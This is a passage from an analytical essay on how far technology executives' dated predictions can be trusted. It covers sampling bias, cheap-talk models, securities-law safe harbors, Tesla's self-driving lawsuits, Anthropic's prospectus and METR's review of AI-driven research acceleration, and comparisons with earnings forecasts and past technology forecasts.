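A fair sample would contain every dated statement by a fixed list of people, collected before anyone knew the outcomes. The list has to come from a rule that ignores how people's predictions turned out. Luu, for instance, evaluated futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones instead of choosing them himself. That helps, but some of them may be well known because of a few striking successes or failures. For executives, a better rule would take the heads of all companies that had raised a certain amount of money by a certain date, including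 companies that later closed.

The sample should include dull statements, such as Waymo's promise to open in two more cities. It should also keep unresolved predictions, with their minimum stretch factors. Whoever collects the predictions should decide beforehand whether a date that an executive repeats in ten interviews counts as one prediction or ten.

Collecting statements early matters because people misremember what they expected. *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity* (2009) found that people who had given up on starting a business recalled lower odds of success than they had stated while they were trying. Executives asked today what they expected in 2020 could make the same error.

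Even a complete sample is of little use if the statements are too vague. In December 2024, *The National Law Review* published 65 expert predictions about AI and law for 2025. Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* split them into 141 claims and checked every one. The predictions had no probabilities, firm deadlines or criteria, and the paper found many of them almost impossible to get wrong.

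A fair sample would remove the distortions that the press and archives add, but founders' optimism and investors' preference for early dates would still affect the results. That is appropriate if the aim is to measure how often executives' statements come true, because both influence what executives say.

### Executives who were too pessimistic

Famous predictions about older technologies often underestimate them instead. Pestov's list includes William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, who said in 1876 that the telephone had "too many shortcomings" to be a serious means of communication. Scientific American cites William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, who thought Britain didn't need telephones because it had plenty of messenger boys. Someone who read only these remarks would conclude that insiders underestimate technology, the opposite of what Grady's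 archive alone would suggest.

Both men were talking about a rival's technology. Western Union and the Post Office ran telegraph networks, which the telephone threatened. Steve Ballmer was in a similar position when he dismissed the iPhone in 2007, since Microsoft sold software for competing phones.

Ken Olsen's case is less clear. Olsen co-founded Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold computers to laboratories and businesses. In 1977 he reportedly said that nobody had any reason to have a computer at home. He later explained that he had meant a central computer that would control things like the lights and heating, not a personal computer. If so, he was right for decades. But most people take the remark to be about personal computers, and in that case he was badly wrong. He too would have been dismissing other companies' products, because Apple, Commodore and Tandy all launched home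 computers that year.

Executives may disparage rivals' technology because it suits them or because they know less about it. But the pattern could also come from selection, since executives must have dismissed many rival products that did go on to fail, and those correct dismissals don't get listed.

Some executives have underestimated their own products, as OpenAI did with its models' discoveries in 2026 and Anthropic with its sales. There is little evidence that the most famous example is real, however. Scientific American quotes Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, as saying in 1943 that there was a world market for "maybe five computers".

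Robert Metcalfe's mistake doesn't fit the rivalry explanation either. Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet networking standard and founded a company to sell it, predicted in a 1995 column that the internet would collapse the following year. When it didn't, he blended the column at a conference and drank it. He had left his company years before he wrote the column, and the internet didn't compete with Ethernet.

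## What do executives gain or risk by predicting?

Executives who predict an early date can attract money, staff and customers straight away, and they rarely face heavy penalties under US law if they miss it. Courts and regulators punish false claims about what a product does today far more often than wrong claims about what it will do later. Some incentives, however, encourage executives to predict later dates. Listeners can still learn something from a biased speaker's predictions.

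### How much cheap talk can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a well-informed speaker can convey to a listener whose interests differ from hers. In the model, she can reveal only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the further apart their interests are, the fewer ranges she can distinguish.

Suppose an executive knows how many years her product will take. The listener wants to estimate that time accurately but knows only that any wait from zero to ten years is equally likely. The executive wants the estimate to be one year too low, perhaps because investors pay more for a product that is nearly ready.

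An executive can't credibly name the exact number of years. If the listener believed her, she would say "four" when the truth was five. He would learn to add a year, she would subtract another, and eventually the number would mean nothing.

But two vague messages can be credible if "soon" means any wait of up to seven years. A listener who hears "soon" estimates 3.5 years, the middle of that range, and one who hears "not soon" estimates 8.5. An executive whose product is exactly seven years away wants the listener to estimate six, which is 2.5 years from both estimates, so she has no preference between the messages. She prefers "soon" if the wait is shorter and "not soon" if it is longer, so she has no reason to lie.

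If she wants the estimate to be *b* years too low, the dividing line *x* is where the two messages suit her equally well:

$$(x-b)-\frac{x}{2}=\frac{x+10}{2}-(x-b), \quad\text{so}\quad x=5+2b.$$

When *b* is 2, "soon" covers every wait up to nine years. When *b* reaches 2.5, it covers all ten years, so the message gives the listener no information. The table's last column shows the listener's root-mean-square error.

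| How much too low she wants the estimate to be | Most ranges she can convey | Listener's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | She can give the exact date | 0 |
| 6 months | 3 | 1.3 years |
| 1 year | 2 | 1.8 years |
| 2 years | 2 | 2.5 years |
| 2.5 years or more | 1 | 2.9 years |

Real listeners are worse off than the one in the model, because they have to guess how biased the executive is, and she may be wrong about the date herself. But lying usually has some penalty, if only embarrassment. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers this case, which falls between cheap talk and claims that anyone can verify. In Kartik's model, speakers exaggerate, and those with the best news make the same claim as others whose news is slightly less good. If this holds for technology, a company one year from success and another two years away might both say "next year".

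### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an action can be convincing evidence of a quality if it is harder for people who lack that quality. In his example, if able people find a degree easier to earn, employers can treat it as a sign of ability even if the course teaches nothing useful.

A delivery contract can work the same way. Suppose a company earns $10 million if it delivers on time and loses $40 million if it is late. If it thinks it has a 90% chance of delivering on time, it expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = $5 million. At 50%, it expects to lose $15 million. It breaks even at 80%, so signing suggests that the company thinks its chance is at least that high.

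Signing a contract with penalties for failure is evidence that a company believes its prediction, but the company can still be wrong. The evidence is weaker if the project's failure would bankrupt the company anyway, because it would then never pay the penalty. The size of the penalties in Helion's contract with Microsoft and their exact triggers are not public.

### What pushes dates earlier or later

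Predicting that a technology will arrive soon helps companies raise money, and the sums can be large. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. An early date can also raise the value of the executive's own shares, and it helps companies recruit engineers, who like to join projects that seem about to succeed.

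Predicting an early date also persuades customers to buy now instead of waiting. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla Clears Hurdle in Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*, Elon Musk got customers to pay thousands of dollars for Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature, which needs constant supervision, while repeatedly predicting that it would soon live up to its name. These predictions were part of Tesla's marketing. Tesla doesn't pay for traditional advertising and reaches buyers partly through Musk's personal Twitter account, according to a court ruling excerpted by Tushnet (2025) in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*.

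Executives also have reasons to predict later dates or give no date at all. Talk of an imminent breakthrough may alarm the public, as IBM's marketing department feared in the 1950s, or prompt legislators to act. A carmaker that says its cars drive themselves may have to pay when they crash. Announcing a better product too early can stop people from buying the current one. And an executive who expects to still be in the job when the predicted date arrives has a reason to choose a date she can meet.

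A company can therefore express more confidence to one audience than to another. In 2020 and 2021, Musk publicly promised full autonomy by the end of each year. According to the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, Tesla's letters to California's vehicle regulator during that period were "equivocal" about meeting the year-end date and explained that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement".

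### Do AI leaders warn of danger in order to advertise?

Some critics think AI leaders' warnings are really advertising, since a product that could threaten humanity must be very powerful. Strict safety rules might also burden smaller competitors more than the company that asks for them. OpenAI got a lot of publicity in February 2019 when it withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The timing of recent warnings can also look convenient. In September 2026 Dario Amodei urged AI companies to slow down while his company, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

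The best evidence against this theory is what Anthropic told investors. If danger sold shares, the company should have stressed it in its prospectus. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October version, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the prospectus played down the danger "quite a lot". He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and presented Anthropic as a normal company. This is one writer's judgment, but companies have legal reasons to exaggerate their risks in a prospectus. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), Amodei spoke in the video for investors of creating "an age of miracles", but also said that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully.

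Some of the warnings also came before the products. In February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

Executives' warnings about AI are probably mostly sincere, but they can still help a company. A warning that AI will soon be able to design weapons or replace workers is also a prediction about what the technology will be able to do, which may attract investors. The date in such a warning deserves as much scepticism as the date in any other prediction. An executive who calls for the whole industry to slow down also gives up little until other companies agree.

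### Forecasts and the law

A US law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, gives companies a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements. Investors who sue over a forecast lose if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

This protection helped Tesla defeat a lawsuit over one of Musk's factory targets. In 2017 he said that Tesla could make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, a rate it reached about six months late. Investors sued, alleging that factory staff had told him the goal was unreasonable. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* explains that the investors lost in January 2021 because the safe harbor covers aspirations that come with meaningful warnings and because disagreement inside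 a company doesn't by itself prove an intent to deceive.

The safe harbor doesn't stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, from bringing a case. It covers only companies that already file reports with the SEC, which leaves out private start-ups such as Helion. It also excludes IPOs, where buyers can sue over a false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Courts may still consider specific warnings given with a forecast, so companies going public have some protection.

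Companies can also argue that a statement was "puffery", meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. This defence gives executives a reason to be vague. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) describes a March 2025 ruling on Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The judge dismissed claims over the phrase "fully driverless" but let claims over "Level 4 autonomy" go ahead, although the two meant much the same, because the technical term was harder to assess at that stage. *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (Paul, Weiss, 2026), written by GM's lawyers, reports that the judge dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers in February 2026.

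Phrases such as "we believe" can also help protect companies in court. A California judge dismissed a suit over AI claims by the software company GitLab in August 2025, partly because of such phrases. Pao and colleagues, who work for a law firm that advises companies, expect some firms to move towards broader, less precise descriptions, whereas forecasting platforms ask for specific, precise predictions.

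### Tesla's self-driving statements in court

Investors have so far failed to make Tesla pay for Musk's missed self-driving dates. One group sued over statements he and the company made from 2019 to 2023, but a district judge dismissed the case in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reported that she found most of the statements to be protected forecasts, too general, or not false when made. Electrek noted that Tesla's lawyers had defended some of Musk's dates as puffery, meaning claims that no reasonable investor would rely on.

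*Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal* reports that the investors could have rewritten their complaint but instead appealed, and lost in December 2025. The Ninth Circuit considered eight statements about timing and ruled that at least four were clearly opinions. To win on those, the investors generally had to show that Musk didn't honestly believe his dates or that he misled people by leaving out facts. The judges also gave weight to Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology might take longer than planned. Musk sold a large share of his available stock, but he did so after the bad news came out, and he may have needed the cash to buy Twitter.

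The court decided only that the investors hadn't alleged enough to go to trial, so the ruling doesn't show that Musk's dates were reasonable. The court also marked the decision as non-precedential. In January 2026 the judges refused to rehear the case, according to *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (Mealey's, 2026).

A newer suit in Texas covers people who bought shares between April 2023 and 22 June 2025, the day Tesla's Austin taxi service opened, according to CFO Dive. In April 2026, Tesla asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, 2026, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*).

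Customers have also had trouble suing Tesla. In August 2025 a judge allowed some Californian owners to sue as a group, but the Ninth Circuit reversed this on 16 October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reported that the judges found no proof that all the owners had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling did not decide whether that statement was true.

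### False claims about the present

Executives have paid much more for lying about what their products could already do.

| Company | Claim | Reality | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos, blood testing | Its machine could run a full range of tests on a few drops of blood | It could run only a few | More than 11 years in prison for the founder, Elizabeth Holmes |
| Nikola, electric trucks | Its first truck worked | The truck in its video was rolling downhill | Four-year sentence for the founder, Trevor Milton; President Trump pardoned him in 2025 |
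| Delphia, investment advice | It used AI on clients' data to choose investments | It had no such system | $225,000 penalty in 2024 |
| Presto, restaurant software | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People helped with most orders | SEC order in 2025, with no fine |
| Nate, shopping app | AI completed customers' purchases | Prosecutors say workers did it by hand | Fraud charges against the founder in 2025 |

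Claims about the present are easier to prove false than predictions, since a prosecutor can show that a truck had no working engine on the day its maker said it ran. In 2018, Elon Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle SEC charges over one such claim, Musk's tweet that he had "funding secured" to take the company private.

A forecast can still be fraud if the speaker knows it is false. Theranos told investors to expect about $100 million in revenue in 2014 and $1 billion in 2015, and prosecutors alleged that its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, knew sales would be tiny. According to the SEC, revenue in 2014 was little more than $100,000. But prosecutors can rarely show that an executive knew a technology would be late, because someone who fails at something nobody has done before may have honestly expected to succeed.

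Lawsuits over claims about AI are becoming more common. Pao and colleagues count seven securities suits related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first nine months of 2025. They also report that the SEC made companies' descriptions of their AI a priority for its 2026 examinations.

### Anthropic's prospectus

The safe harbor doesn't cover IPOs, so Anthropic had to word its forecasts without that protection when it sold shares in November 2026. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 10 November, the company announced that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate. Anthropic can meet it by either observing or expecting this doubling.

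*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it based its conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

Zinner also compared the filing with earlier versions. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened. Anthropic also said in the first amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the second that it had met it.

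The announcement would be hard to attack in court. Anthropic said that it had made a decision, which is true, and that it based the decision on an expectation, which investors would have to show was insincere or misleading. This wording also avoided implying that Anthropic had measured a doubling. But as Zinner points out, the company didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Liability made Anthropic more precise about its reasons, but outsiders still didn't get a prediction they could score.

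Outside evidence suggests the claim is more than hype. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the speed-up came from AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed the threshold. But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Readers can't fully check any of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

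Anthropic's incentives were mixed. Faster progress appeals to investors, and Mowshowitz says the company told them it would lose to its rivals if it couldn't use AI to improve AI. But meeting the threshold also draws attention to the risk of losing control of that process. Anthropic also had a legal reason to disclose the acceleration, since buyers could have sued if it had known and said nothing. So it is hard to tell whether the company was advertising its progress or protecting itself.

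### What earnings forecasts show

Managers of public companies regularly forecast their companies' earnings, so researchers have thousands of dated, numerical predictions to study. These forecasts tend to be too high when made long before the results and too low when made shortly before. Managers like to beat expectations, and a low late forecast makes that easier. In 2004 the accounting researchers Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki found a similar pattern in stock analysts' forecasts, which started the year too high and fell to a level companies could beat. The pattern was strongest when the company or its managers were about to sell shares.

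Jonathan Rogers and Phillip Stocken reported in 2005 that managers also biased their forecasts to suit their incentives, mainly when investors would have had difficulty detecting the bias. Companies in financial trouble issued more optimistic forecasts, while those with few competitors issued less optimistic ones, perhaps because high profits attract new rivals. Some optimism is probably sincere, since Paul Hribar and Holly Yang found that overconfident chief executives issue more optimistic forecasts and are more likely to miss them.

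Reputation gives managers some incentive to forecast accurately. Investors react more strongly to forecasts from companies whose past forecasts were accurate. Chief executives whose forecasts are much too high or too low are also more likely to lose their jobs, but mainly when the company is doing badly.

The effect of lawsuits is less clear. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies and found that more of them issued forecasts after the safe harbor became law. Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that companies disclosed less after shareholders sued them. Fear of lawsuits may therefore reduce the number of forecasts without improving them.

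Executives are easier to hold accountable for earnings forecasts than for technology predictions. The company publishes the result within about a year, accounting rules define what counts as earnings, and the same manager is usually still there. Ford, by contrast, replaced Mark Fields as chief executive nine months after he promised a driverless car for 2021. If bias grows when predictions are hard to check, predictions about distant technology should be more optimistic than earnings forecasts.

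Waymo's yearly target for new cities is the nearest equivalent to an earnings forecast in the self-driving record. The deadline was near and the cities were easy to count. Waymo met or beat the target, much as managers beat their own short-term earnings forecasts, though incentives may not be the only reason.

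## What do executives know that outsiders do not?

Technology executives know about results they haven't released, methods they haven't published, money they plan to spend and projects that have quietly failed. Most of this puts them months ahead of outsiders. This knowledge can make their predictions about the next product much more accurate, but it helps little with predictions about the next decade.

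### How long information stays private

*How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders, presents the views of Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, on what people inside AI companies learn before everyone else. One of his examples is GPT-4, which finished the main stage of its training about seven months before OpenAI released it in March 2023. During those months, OpenAI's executives could have appeared to predict much of what AI would soon do by describing a model they already had.

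Private methods can stay useful for longer, because several generations of models may depend on one idea. OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months. It was the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to split computing power between a bigger model and more training data. Shlegeris thinks they would have helped outsiders predict AI progress, but he doubts that companies have many such secrets now, since models that anyone can download aren't far behind the best private ones.

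Executives' spending plans extend furthest into the future. A large data centre usually takes a year or more to build, so an AI company knows roughly how much computing power it will have in two years. Outsiders can estimate this too, from construction sites, suppliers' accounts and announcements to investors, but they know much less about how the company will use it. When METR studied Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, it planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped that check partway through, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

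Failures can stay private the longest. Lockheed Martin took at least three years to confirm that it had given up on its fusion reactor. AI companies have trained large models and never released them. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor suggest in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that such a model may have run into technical trouble, or may have been too small an improvement to be worth releasing. Outsiders see only that nothing has come out, but an executive knows why, so she should be able to postpone her predicted date before outsiders postpone theirs.

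| What the company knows | Example | How long outsiders waited | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased results | GPT-4's abilities | About 7 months | The next product |
| Methods | The reasoning method behind o1 | About 10 months to learn that it worked | The next few products |
| Spending plans | Computing power on order | Often not long for the total, but the split may never come out | How large models can be in two or three years |
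| Failures | Lockheed Martin's cancelled reactor | At least 3 years | Whether a date is still possible |

### An estimate of 2.5 months

Shlegeris guessed that access to everything an employee at a leading AI company normally sees would be as useful to him as a crystal ball showing what he would know 2.5 months later. The typical AI company employee he had asked gave a similar answer, but he hadn't done a proper survey.

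This is one person's guess, and he was asking what would help him make AI safer, not predict dates. The private knowledge he values most is about how companies train their models to behave well, which is little help in predicting when AI will write most software. He also talks to AI company staff constantly, so he knows more of what insiders know than most readers do.

A chief executive is probably further ahead than an employee. Buck and Anders estimate that a technical employee learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. If foresight is proportional to this knowledge, the chief executive's lead over the outsider is still under five months.

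A lead of 2.5 months covers 42% of the period in a six-month prediction, 7% in a three-year one and 2% in a ten-year one. Insiders should therefore do best on short-term predictions about their own companies. But Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code was short-term and, if he meant Anthropic's code, about his own company, and it was still wrong for merged code.

Insiders can also be surprised by how the public reacts to their technology or by what a competitor builds. The success of ChatGPT in late 2022 seems to have surprised even the people who had worked on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies.

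Shlegeris expected the gap between what insiders and outsiders know to shrink at first, because competition was forcing companies to release models sooner. Even when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, the company published test results a month after its staff began using it. But he thought the gap could become much larger if one company used AI to speed up its own research and pulled ahead. That company would be under less pressure to release its best models, and its staff might gossip less. Companies might also sell finished applications that reveal little about the models inside them. Disclosure laws could narrow the gap. California already requires companies to report every three months on risks from models they use internally.

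Each month of foresight is also worth more when progress is faster. If models improve twice as fast, they progress as much in 2.5 months as they used to in five.

### The case against deferring to insiders

Until shortly before Narayanan and his co-authors wrote their essay in December 2024, AI company leaders had been assuring the public that models would keep improving as companies made them larger. Then news reports revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all struggled with their next models, and many insiders began to promote a different approach, in which models spend longer reasoning about each problem. Narayanan and his co-authors took the sudden change as evidence that insiders had been guessing like everyone else.

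They accept that insiders see unreleased results, but say this puts them ahead by "at most a few months", which matters little in a three-year forecast. They also think people overestimate what companies are hiding. Insiders had long hinted that the public would be more worried if it knew what they knew. When whistleblowers came forward, they revealed new facts about OpenAI's safety procedures but relied mostly on the same speculation as everyone else.

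Narayanan and colleagues also give little weight to technical expertise, because universities have plenty of it and extending a trend line doesn't require much. They argue that business and social factors affect the course of AI at least as much as technical ones, and that engineers who neglect these factors become overconfident. They also take insiders' commercial motives into account.

Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted the argument with approval on his blog on 19 December. The next day OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it scored about 25% on the FrontierMath test, where the previous best was about 2%. OpenAI's leaders must have known that a jump was coming while outsiders were debating whether progress had stalled. But they were ahead by weeks or months, which fits the essay's argument. Narayanan and colleagues had also said, without having seen o3, that longer reasoning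 was likely to bring rapid short-term gains.

Their advice to stop deferring to insiders has so far held up better on AI's effects on society than on its capabilities. They thought deference was least justified on the social effects, and company leaders have since forecast capabilities better than most outsiders.

### Company managers against stock analysts

Finance offers better measurements, because managers and outside analysts both forecast a company's earnings per share. Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, found that analysts were more accurate when a company's fortunes moved with the wider economy, for example with gross domestic product or energy costs. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on their own decisions, which outsiders found hard to anticipate.

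Managers' advantage also fades quickly. Researchers found that managers' forecasts were more accurate than the weekly averages of analysts' forecasts made up to four weeks later. After that, analysts had time to absorb what the managers had said and add newer information.

Another test is how insiders trade their own companies' shares, since they are risking their own money. Leslie Jeng, Andrew Metrick and Richard Zeckhauser reported in 2003 that the shares American insiders bought later beat comparable investments by more than 6% a year. About a quarter of the gain came within five days of the purchase and half within a month. The shares insiders sold did not do unusually badly, probably because executives often sell for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects, such as to buy a house or spread their risk.

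Some insider trades are much more informative than others. In a 2012 paper, Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Lukasz Pomorski separated insiders who traded in the same month every year from those who traded irregularly. The routine trades did not predict returns, while following the irregular ones earned about an extra 0.8% a month.

Insiders sometimes anticipate bad news long before it arrives. Bin Ke, Steven Huddart and Kathy Petroni found in 2003 that insiders sold more shares three to nine quarters before a run of rising earnings ended. They sold few extra shares in the last two quarters, when a sale would have looked most suspicious. Because the law restricts trading on private information, all these results probably understate what insiders know.

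The studies suggest that insiders know more, mostly about their own companies and mostly for a short time. These findings are only a rough guide to predictions about technology, because managers forecast earnings a year or so ahead for a business that already exists, while an executive who promises a fusion plant is forecasting something nobody has built. Her prediction also depends on regulators, customers' habits and the price of competing products, which are outside her company, as the wider economy is for a manager forecasting earnings. An executive may know exactly how well her robotaxi drives in Phoenix and have no better idea than a transport analyst of when another city will allow it or how many people will give up their cars.

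### Failures that haven't happened yet

Insiders can also be wrong about their own systems, because some faults appear only after a very long period of use. Cotra and Narayanan discuss this problem in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, using the examples of self-driving cars and AI agents that book travel. Developers have to test such systems in the real world and wait for the failures they need to learn from, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

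Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, calculated in 2016 how long the wait could be. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same rate, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be about

$$e^{-1.09\,n/100{,}000{,}000}.$$

If self-driving cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, they would have a 5% chance of driving about 275 million miles without one. A company's cars would therefore have to drive that far without a death for it to be 95% confident that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

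Carmakers can gather evidence of safety faster by using simulations, larger fleets and data on minor crashes. But when executives promised driverless cars by 2020 or 2021, nobody inside or outside their companies had the data to show that the cars would be safe enough. The executives had better information than outsiders about everyday driving, which may have made them overconfident.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

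Outsiders occasionally get to check a company's private evidence. METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR could use Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews much as an employee would, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this access had limits. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR saw the scores of unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

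METR concluded, partly from an index that combines many benchmarks, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. By METR's main estimate, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR's staff weren't unanimous, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

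Private data were most useful for ruling out explanations. Chan and Huamani report that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as the cause of the current acceleration. An outsider who saw only the released models would have struggled to do this. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but was much less sure of this.

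Some of the private evidence could easily have misled an executive. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls very little weight and estimated that the company's overall acceleration was about twofold. Brinsa points out that an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. Even people with full access didn't agree on how much AI was helping. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that AI was speeding up its research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

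Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted details that it said could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

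There is some reason to trust METR, because it has criticized Anthropic's evidence even when it agreed with the conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the conclusion was true but that Anthropic's report didn't establish it. The staff survey behind the argument was too small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its own view on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

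An outside check can also show that a company has disclosed less than it knows. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling, according to Brinsa. In a private version, the company's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

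Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's findings led many people to expect faster progress. They did not surprise him, because they matched what the companies had been saying and what he had inferred from public trends. METR published no forecasts for future models, so although it vouched for Anthropic's pace in October 2026, it did not vouch for any date Anthropic's executives have named.

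## Which signals have forecast technology better than executives' dates?

Trends in measurable quantities, such as a product's cost or the number of components on a chip, have the best record. Researchers have tested them on dozens of technologies. Risky actions, such as taking the safety driver out of a car, seem to be better evidence than a date given in an interview, but this is based on only a handful of cases, and some of them contradict it.

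| Signal | Evidence so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in cost and performance | Tests on 62 technologies, plus studies of old forecasts | Strong |
| Length of task that AI can complete | A fairly steady trend since 2019, but a disputed link to real work | Moderate |
| Removing the safety driver | Two successes and one failure | Fairly weak |
| Formal documents instead of interviews | A few cases, mostly favourable | Fairly weak |
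| Accepting liability | A few carmakers | Weak |
| Capital spending | Expensive failures as well as successes | Weak |
| Bets offered or declined | A few cases, hard to interpret | Weak |
| Statements against interest | A few cases, hard to interpret | Weak |
| Contracts with penalties | Helion's contract isn't due until 2028 | Untested |

### How past forecasts turned out

In a 2013 study, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues examined nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, did better than opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. An executive's date is usually an expert's opinion about timing. Quantitative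 trend analysis also did best in a 2012 retrospective by Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the 2013 study.

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if its error was at most 30% of the horizon, or a stretch factor between 0.7 and 1.3. If Waymo's Phoenix service counts, Chris Urmson's 2015 aim would pass with a factor of 1.2 and Sergey Brin's 2012 prediction would fail with 1.6. Of the forecasts they studied, about 38% of those with horizons of up to ten years passed, but only 14% of longer ones did. Events came early about as often as late. Nearly all of the dates executives missed on self-driving and fusion were too early, so the ordinary difficulty of forecasting can't fully explain their errors.

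*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a more flattering result. Kott and Perconti, who held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sets of writings, mostly from the 1990s, including a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76.

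Kott and Perconti compare this with two older studies. Albright (2002) reviewed forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked 18 predictions from 1981 about mental health care, half of which were that something would not happen.

| Study | Subject | Horizon | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology | Up to 10 years | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology | 11 years or more | 14% |
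| Kott and Perconti | Military technology | 20–30 years | 76% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | Mental health care | 30 years | 72% |
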